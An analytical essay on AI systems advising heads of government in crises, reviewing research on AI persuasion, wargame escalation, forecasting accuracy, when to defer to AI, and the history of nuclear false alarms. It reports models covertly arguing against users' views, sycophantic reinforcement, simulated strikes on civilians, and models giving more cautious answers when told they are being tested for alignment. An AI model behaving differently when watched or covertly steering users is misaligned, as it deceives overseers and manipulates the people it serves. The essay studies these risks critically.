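In experiments, chatbots instructed to change people's minds have been more persuasive than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid skilled people to compete with AI. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, the AI was over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

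The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Its advantage applies to a president who reads long answers on a screen but may not apply to one who hears a short spoken briefing. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among people who knew relatively more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively less (7.0 points).

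Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

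| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The single point could easily be chance, although the covert effect on the broader measure of attitudes was just statistically significant. The 21 points come from a survey taken straight after the conversation, so some of the shift may have faded within days. A side experiment offers some evidence that such effects can last. People discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60 per cent of the initial effect remained three weeks later.

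Covert argument had little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to make it. Basic income came up in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. Those who did still changed their views far less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also noticed the slant slightly and became a little less willing to keep using the chatbot.

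A president who asks a chatbot whether a blockade would work has raised the subject himself and may discuss it for an hour, so the chatbot would not be limited by the lack of openings that reduced the covert effect. His situation is closer to the open conversation, except that he may not know the chatbot is trying to persuade him. However, Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, so a shift of 21 points is probably too high an estimate for a leader's settled views. Views on a crisis in an unfamiliar country might shift by closer to that amount.

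Both teams told their chatbots to argue for a chosen position, and in the Velez experiment that meant arguing against what people believed. A sycophantic model argues for what the leader already believes, with the same fluency and supply of facts. It is less likely to change his choice, since he already favours it, but it can still turn a hesitant preference into a firm one. A leader who is hesitating about a war may be the one a frank adviser could most usefully have stopped.

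## How good is AI strategic advice, and when should a leader follow it?

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. It is much less clear whether they give good advice on what to do in a crisis, because researchers have mostly recorded which options the models choose, with no right answers to compare them with. An AI system can be more accurate than a leader but still not accurate enough to justify a military strike. Some objections to deferring to AI would hold even if it were nearly always right.

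### Early tests on war and diplomacy

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of the military and foreign policy of imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A leader who consults a model a few times might never see it make such a choice, even if a government whose staff consult it every day probably would.

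*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion between players or simply asked for the team's moves. Nobody knows which moves would have worked, so the disagreement with experts doesn't prove that the models gave bad advice, but advice is hard to trust when it changes with the format of the question.

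The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested AI models on a wider range of foreign policy choices in its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the other models did. An official who chose one of these three because it was cheap or already installed would also get more hawkish advice, probably without knowing it. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

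*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets AI models chose to strike. In each of 90 simulated air wars, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a fixed list. The list included strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, which the laws of war forbid.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes |
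|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 picked a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. An officer reviewing its recommendations would rarely find this fault, and people stop checking when faults are rare. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns. Drinkall estimated those deaths from a few historical attacks on each kind of target, so the rise is more informative than the numbers themselves.

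### Simulated nuclear crises

Companies have since replaced all of those models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. This is how often each model reached four levels of escalation:

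| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of the games both sides made nuclear signals, but signals include alerts and demonstrations in which nobody uses a weapon. The tactical column may also overstate actual use, because a side that skipped tactical weapons and threatened a strategic strike would still have passed the tactical level on the scale. Each model seems to have had 14 chances to reach each level, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two cases. In both, a rule that simulated accidents had turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. Gemini's single case was the only all-out war that a model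 chose deliberately.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. It passed the tactical level in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a government that tested a model without deadlines could get quite different advice from it on the last day of an ultimatum.

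No model made a concession in 329 turns of play, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. When losing, models at most reduced the violence. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, so a leader whose AI adviser never suggests concessions could miss a way to end a crisis.

However, every one of Payne's games had a winner, and a model playing to win may behave differently from one advising a president. When CSIS researchers let other models write their own options in nuclear scenarios instead of choosing from a list, the models often proposed conditions or diplomacy backed by pressure. Payne's games also had no human players, so they can't show whether people in the same position would have escalated less.

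### The same question, different answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country was deciding and sometimes added sentences saying that its survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

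In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. That second figure averaged 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. In the earlier CSIS benchmark, the United States had often received more escalatory advice than China or Russia, so it would be unwise to assume that language models in general favour restraint by any one country. Some of the differences may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues avoid calling them bias.

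The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases, and in 24 per cent a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A leader would have to ask more than once to see this inconsistency, but consistent answers aren't necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often. The benchmark doesn't define correct answers or include human results, and experts might disagree with one another just as much.

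Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also change the advice. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average score was 20.7. When the question began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score dropped, and the average fell to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

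Real leaders don't rate wars on a scale from a five-line summary, so neither figure predicts the advice a president would get from these models. The difference between the figures is the useful result, because a government that buys a model for its caution in an announced safety test may get a less cautious adviser than it expects.

### Forecasting against skilled humans

Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, and human experts set a low standard for accuracy. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how fundamentally respected analysts disagreed about the cold war (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. He later identified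 a small group of "superforecasters", many of them amateurs, who forecast much better than others. They have become the usual benchmark for AI forecasts.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals won by about 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which could easily have been chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, thinks language models are now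 close to competing with the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete.

Another comparison, ForecastBench, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so current systems are being compared with two-year-old forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

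Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, also found that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets, and that none of its 527 forecasters reliably beat that price. A system could therefore do well on those questions largely by copying the price. The Metaculus result is better evidence of parity, because its professionals answered the same questions in the same season.

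Few leaders have superforecasters on their staff. If their advisers are more like Tetlock's experts, a good AI forecaster may well predict events better than they do, although the advisers may have secret intelligence that it lacks. A leader would probably do best to use both the AI and the advisers. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets on hard questions, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the markets alone.

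The best forecasters are specialised systems that search for evidence and combine many estimates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. A president who types a question into a chatbot may therefore get a worse forecast than these competitions suggest.

Leaders usually need conditional forecasts, such as whether a war will break out if they impose a blockade and whether it will if they don't. Alexander notes that researchers still have to find out how well AI makes these forecasts. They are hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened under the option the government rejected.

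*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the conflict in the Middle East as it unfolded, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models reasoned well about military posture and deterrence. They were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous political ones involving several parties. A defence minister could reasonably trust such a model more on how long fuel supplies will last than on whether an ally of the enemy will join the war.

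### When the leader and the AI disagree

A prime minister must judge whether an intelligence report of an imminent attack is true. She judges such reports correctly 60 per cent of the time and her AI system does so 75 per cent of the time, whether the report is true or false. Their errors are independent, and the report is as likely to be true as false before either of them examines it.

The system is right and the leader is wrong in 30 per cent of cases (0.75 × 0.40), and the reverse is true in 15 per cent (0.60 × 0.25). So when they disagree, the system is right two times in three. If she only wanted to be right as often as possible, she would be right to always follow it.

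Some mistakes do much more harm than others, though. Suppose that striking on a false report would do nine times as much harm as failing to strike on a true one. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, striking has an expected harm of 9 × (1 − *p*) and holding back has an expected harm of *p*, so striking is the better choice only when *p* is above 90 per cent. If the system classifies the report as true and the leader disagrees, *p* is 67 per cent. If they agree that it is true, *p* is still only about 82 per cent, because they are both right in 45 per cent of all cases and both wrong in 10 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.55).

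Here is what different rules would lead to over 1,000 such reports, with the harm of one missed strike counted as 1:

| Rule | Strikes on false reports | True reports with no strike | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike when she believes the report | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Strike when the system believes it | 125 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Strike only when both believe it | 50 | 275 | 725 |
| Never strike on this evidence | 0 | 500 | 500 |

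The leader does much better by deferring to the system than by trusting her own judgement, but she would do much better still by not striking at all. A leader who asks only whether the system is more accurate than she is would miss this. The system would have to be right about 86 per cent of the time to justify a strike when she agrees with its advice to strike, and about 93 per cent of the time when she disagrees. Both figures would be higher if false reports were more common than true ones.

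The right answer also depends on the action. A government that mobilises its reserves on a false warning wastes money and disrupts the economy, but failing to mobilise before a real attack can be catastrophic, as Israel found in 1973. If a false mobilisation did a ninth as much harm as a missed one, she should mobilise whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. A warning from the system alone would then be more than enough. She should mobilise even if both of them doubted the report, since it would still have an 18 per cent chance of being true. The same advice can therefore justify calling up troops without justifying an attack.

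A real leader usually has more than two options. If she can put forces on alert and wait an hour for a satellite image, she may not need to rely on her own judgement or the AI's yet.

### Shared errors and unfamiliar crises

A leader and a system that depend on the same intelligence are unlikely to make independent errors. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and the system 75 per cent, independent errors would make both wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If both are instead wrong in 17.5 per cent, their agreement is right 75 per cent of the time rather than 82. The system is also right in 75 per cent of their disagreements rather than 67, because she shares more of its mistakes. Shared errors therefore make the system's agreement weaker evidence and its dissent stronger evidence. Agreement is also weak evidence when the errors coincide because a sycophantic model has picked up her opinion.

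The system's 75 per cent accuracy is also much harder to know than the example implies. Strategic crises differ from one another, and a system that did well in the last ten may be right only half the time in the next. If the leader thinks there is an even chance of this, she should treat the system as 62.5 per cent accurate. When she and the system agree, they are then right about 71 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, the system is right only 53 per cent of the time. This uncertainty removes almost all of the strong case for deferring to the system in a disagreement, even though nobody has found a fault in it.

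A leader could try to learn an AI adviser's accuracy from experience, but a standard statistical test would need about 60 comparable cases to reliably tell an adviser that is right 75 per cent of the time from one that is right 60 per cent of the time. A forecasting tournament can supply that many cases in a season, but no leader will face that many nuclear ultimatums.

One of Payne's games shows the danger of relying on a record from calmer times. GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns and had repeatedly failed to carry out its threats. On the next turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons. But the deadline was approaching, and GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign instead.

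### Reasons not to defer to a better adviser

Some objections to deference would remain even if a system had an excellent record. Drinkall raises the worry that combining people and machines creates a "responsibility gap", in which so many take part in a decision that nobody is clearly responsible for it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, apply this to command. They follow the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz in arguing that war is an act of policy whose means make no sense apart from their political purpose. If designers build political choices into a system, a commander who follows it may be unaware of those choices and so unable to answer for them.

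A leader who signs an order remains formally responsible for it, but accountability also means giving reasons that a parliament or a court can examine. A leader who says "The system is usually right about such reports" has given a decent reason for believing a report, but has not explained why the country should go to war over it.

A leader's reliance on AI also raises an objection about democratic consent, since voters chose the leader to make these decisions and did not choose the model or the company that trained it. The objection is strongest when the leader relies on AI secretly, because voters can't approve of or punish something they don't know about. But few people think a president betrays voters by believing the intelligence service's analysts, even though voters didn't choose the head of that service either.

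Value judgments are harder to delegate to an AI, because no record of accuracy applies to them. The prime minister can't work out from intelligence that a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a missed one. That figure depends on how she weighs foreign lives against those of her own citizens, and certain deaths against possible ones. If she considers a mistaken strike less than twice as bad as a missed one, she should strike whenever the system rates the report as true. A recommendation to strike would therefore depend on a ratio, even if the system didn't state one.

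Chupilkin's experiment suggests how unstable such assumptions can be. The probability of winning had the largest effect on willingness to start a war for 17 of the 20 models. With the sentence about alignment added, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This was mostly because success and public support had less effect than before. The weight given to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. A leader who followed one of these recommendations would be adopting priorities that a few words could change.

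Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry that a generation of officers who defer to good advice may lack the skill to recognise bad advice, because commanders develop judgement by exercising it. This seems a serious problem for generals, who spend decades in training, but it matters less for heads of government, most of whom take office with no practice at running a war.

The best reply to all these objections is that people also die when leaders refuse better advice. In the example, a prime minister who insisted on her own judgement would order 75 more mistaken strikes per 1,000 reports than one who followed the system. The victims would be no better off because a human had made the mistake. Anyone who thinks leaders should decide for themselves has to accept that harm or show that it is smaller than it looks.

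This reply is a strong objection to ignoring a well-tested forecast. If a system has repeatedly proved better at judging whether reports are true, rejecting its estimate protects neither democracy nor anyone's values, since the estimate leaves all the value choices to the leader. The reply is a much weaker reason to adopt a whole recommendation, because people don't agree on what makes one recommendation better than another, and unprecedented crises offer no track record to show that the advice is better. A leader can therefore reasonably let a good system's estimate replace her own while still deciding for herself which risks are worth taking, though this is hard when a chatbot gives an estimate and a recommendation in the same answer.

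### The November 2026 dispute

The same argument divided the leaders of AI companies in November 2026, although they were discussing superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees there had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. On this view, once AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, which they say people should use if the cars are safer than human drivers.

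Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

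Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports Amodei's view that no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying that even if an autocrat decided faster, that would not justify giving up self-government. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products.

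All these companies sell AI and have reasons to sound reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will build. Readers can still judge the arguments on their merits. The comparison with driverless cars works only where people agree on what a failure is and can count enough of them. Regulators can count crashes over millions of miles, but they can't do the same for decisions to go to war. Amodei's principle, which covers security as well as efficiency, would rule out letting an AI system decide on war even if it decided better, but would not stop a leader from using the system's forecasts.

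Amodei argued that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. For a leader in a crisis, delegating tasks can gradually turn into letting AI govern. Identifying a ship's cargo, listing ways to stop the ship, estimating the risks of each option and drafting the order are all individual tasks. If the same system completes all of them and the president signs the order, the president has contributed little except a signature, even though nobody has handed over the power to govern.

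## What changes in a nuclear alert?

A nuclear alert can leave a head of state only a few minutes to decide, and nearly everything the leader knows about the supposed attack comes from machines. In every false warning that has become public, someone recognised the mistake before anyone launched a weapon. This record is encouraging, but it covers few cases, and a more impressive system could remove what helped people catch the errors. An AI system might filter out many false alarms but make the remaining ones more convincing.

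### From the sensor to the president

A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the country would learn of an attack. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch, and radars track the missiles some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor detect different things, so a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. In 1980 the data went to NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command post, a backup post, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

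Officers at these posts could then hold three kinds of conference call:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers judged whether there was a threat.
- A threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect US forces.
- A missile attack conference brought in the president.

In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They held four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and had never held a missile attack conference. Duty officers were therefore judging possible threats about twice a week, but no president had ever had to judge one in a missile attack conference.

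Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of land-based missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven of those minutes to order retaliation. Assessing the warning, reaching the president and carrying out the order would take up the rest.

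A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, that a radar had detected such a missile off Oregon. The object was actually a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

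The Soviet Union allowed more time to discover that an alarm was false. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces the Soviet warning chain from the satellite operators through two higher command centres to the General Staff. The duty officer there would set up a call between the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could send a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch any missiles. They then expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has listed reliable data about a missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed.

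American presidents have kept the option of launching before the enemy's missiles land, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Wright (2015) argues in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that they don't need it. Even if Russia destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines. If Wright is correct, the president's deadline of a few minutes comes more from policy than from the speed of missiles.

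### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack because a test simulation had entered the live warning system.

Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed problems within a minute, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). They received some satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the sensors were working normally and had detected none. The alarm went as high as a threat assessment conference, which dismissed it in under six minutes. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not on board.

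Brown wanted to reassure Carter, but other accounts are more worrying. Wright says that bomber crews went to their aircraft, while Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. According to a National Security Archive headline, screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with the six minutes in Brown's account.

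The date of the alarm that came closest to reaching Carter is also uncertain. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three one morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979 because Gates blamed the false alarm on exercise tapes. But the hour and the numbers better fit a false alarm in June 1980, and Odom is known to have monitored the conference call that night.

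Whichever night this happened, Brzezinski was the closest to a leader of anyone in these incidents, and by this account he believed the warning. He waited for confirmation, which gave others time to find the mistake, but he had no way to find it himself.

### A 46-cent chip

Pavel Podvig reconstructs the June 1980 alarm minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, according to Hart and Goldwater. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A few minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began showing 200 submarine-launched missiles.

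Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed from post to post. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference at 2.39 and a threat assessment conference ten minutes later. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2.58, 33 minutes after the first false reading. Real missiles would have landed by then. Carter read a fact sheet on the incident, and Brzezinski (1980) forwarded the sheet to the Defense Department on 5 June.

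A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused the false alert. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could not see what their equipment was sending, so they were answering questions about numbers that did not appear on their screens.

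The fault recurred on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command started the bombers' engines again and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

Hart and Goldwater thought starting the engines was prudent and denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. GAO, Congress's auditor, was more concerned and testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Podvig thinks the episode shows that a human in the loop guarantees little, because officers gave a lot of weight to random numbers even though the sensors contradicted them.

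The engine starts on 3 June are weak evidence of automation bias. Starting an engine takes little effort and can be reversed, so a commander can reasonably do it even if he thinks the warning is almost certainly false. The engine starts on 6 June are harder to defend, because officers already knew that the system was faulty. Such precautions are also risky if the other side sees them. When reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and so on, a US defence official could not rule it out.

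### Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected one American missile launch, and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command centre, reported that the alarm was false.

Podvig gives several reasons for Petrov's decision. Operators could look at the satellite's pictures as well as the computer's output, and they saw no launch. Petrov thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, and that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new and gave false alarms. Even so, in a BBC interview 30 years later, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50. He thought his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

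The satellite had probably mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket motors, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig's account makes this doubtful. The alarm appears to have gone automatically to the General Staff, as other alarms did from time to time, and nobody has found evidence that officers there considered acting on it. If they had believed it, they would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but the Soviet response did not depend on him alone.

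Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning would not have held in other cases. In November 1979 the screens showed far more than a handful of missiles, so an American officer who reasoned as Petrov did would have had one less reason for doubt. An officer whose system has been right for ten years also has less reason to suspect it than Petrov did.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at a Russian radar station noticed that its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the officers had probably not received the notice.

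This is the only one of the four alarms said to have reached a head of state. The usual account, given by the US military's European Command (EUCOM), is that Russian nuclear forces went on alert and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it. Podvig doubts this because no knowledgeable source without an interest in the story has confirmed it. He also cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

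It is less clear who first doubted the alarm. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) reports that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake and stood down. The radar had correctly detected a rocket. The crew needed Norway's launch notice, which an AI system that searched such notices for a match might have found in seconds.

### Do people reliably catch the errors?

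People caught all four false alarms, but four cases are too few to show that people catch them reliably. If people failed to catch 30 per cent of such alarms, they would still have about a one-in-four chance of catching four in a row.

The record is also selective. If one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, few historians might have survived to study it, so the available cases are mostly ones that ended well. But many successes also go unrecorded. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen thought these occurred two or three times a year.

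Smaller failures are easier to count than catastrophic ones because the people involved survive to report them. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that all but one recognised the mistake, and that one obeyed and put its unit on alert. A failure rate of one in thirty would be good in most jobs, but it is too high for nuclear forces, which have many units and stay on duty for decades.

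In most of these cases, people could also check another sensor or had already learned to distrust the system. They were not in the middle of a war, either. The record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a trusted AI system raised the alarm during a severe crisis.

### The arithmetic of an alarm

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over ten million days, there would be about 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Even with a sensor this accurate, an alarm would therefore mean only about a 1 per cent chance of attack (99 ÷ 10,099).

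An alarm is much more reliable when a second sensor of the same quality confirms it, provided the two sensors' errors are independent. Both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, but they would give false alarms on the same day only about ten times.

| What happens | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 1% |
| A second, independent sensor also gives an alarm | 91% |
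| The second sensor detects nothing | 0.01% |
| An AI system confirms the alarm from the first sensor's data | 1% |
| One sensor gives an alarm when the chance of attack that day was already 1 in 100 | 91% |

The third row resembles the position of the American officers in 1979 and 1980, whose displays warned of an attack while their sensors detected none. In November 1979, four command posts showed an attack because they were all displaying the same error from NORAD. Their agreement could look like strong confirmation, but it added no evidence because the displays were not independent.

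An AI system that reads only the first sensor's output has the same problem. Suppose it confirms 99 per cent of real alarms and 95 per cent of false ones, because whatever misled the sensor usually misleads the AI too. The AI's agreement would raise the chance of attack from 0.98 to 1.02 per cent. A president who counted the AI as a second sensor would think the chance was 91 per cent.

AI could add more if it picked up information the existing software misses, such as the difference between sunlight on clouds and a rocket motor. Suppose it rejected nine out of ten false alarms while keeping 99 per cent of the real ones. An alarm that got through would have about a 9 per cent chance of being real. That would be an improvement, though the system would also miss about two attacks in 100 instead of one. But officers would see a false alarm about once every 27 years instead of once every three.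 Many would never see one in their career, and might reasonably assume that an alarm from such a reliable system must be real, even though ten out of eleven would still be false.

The actual numbers are unknown, and nobody can measure the daily chance of a nuclear attack. Four false alarms in less than two years were serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a higher rate than in the example.

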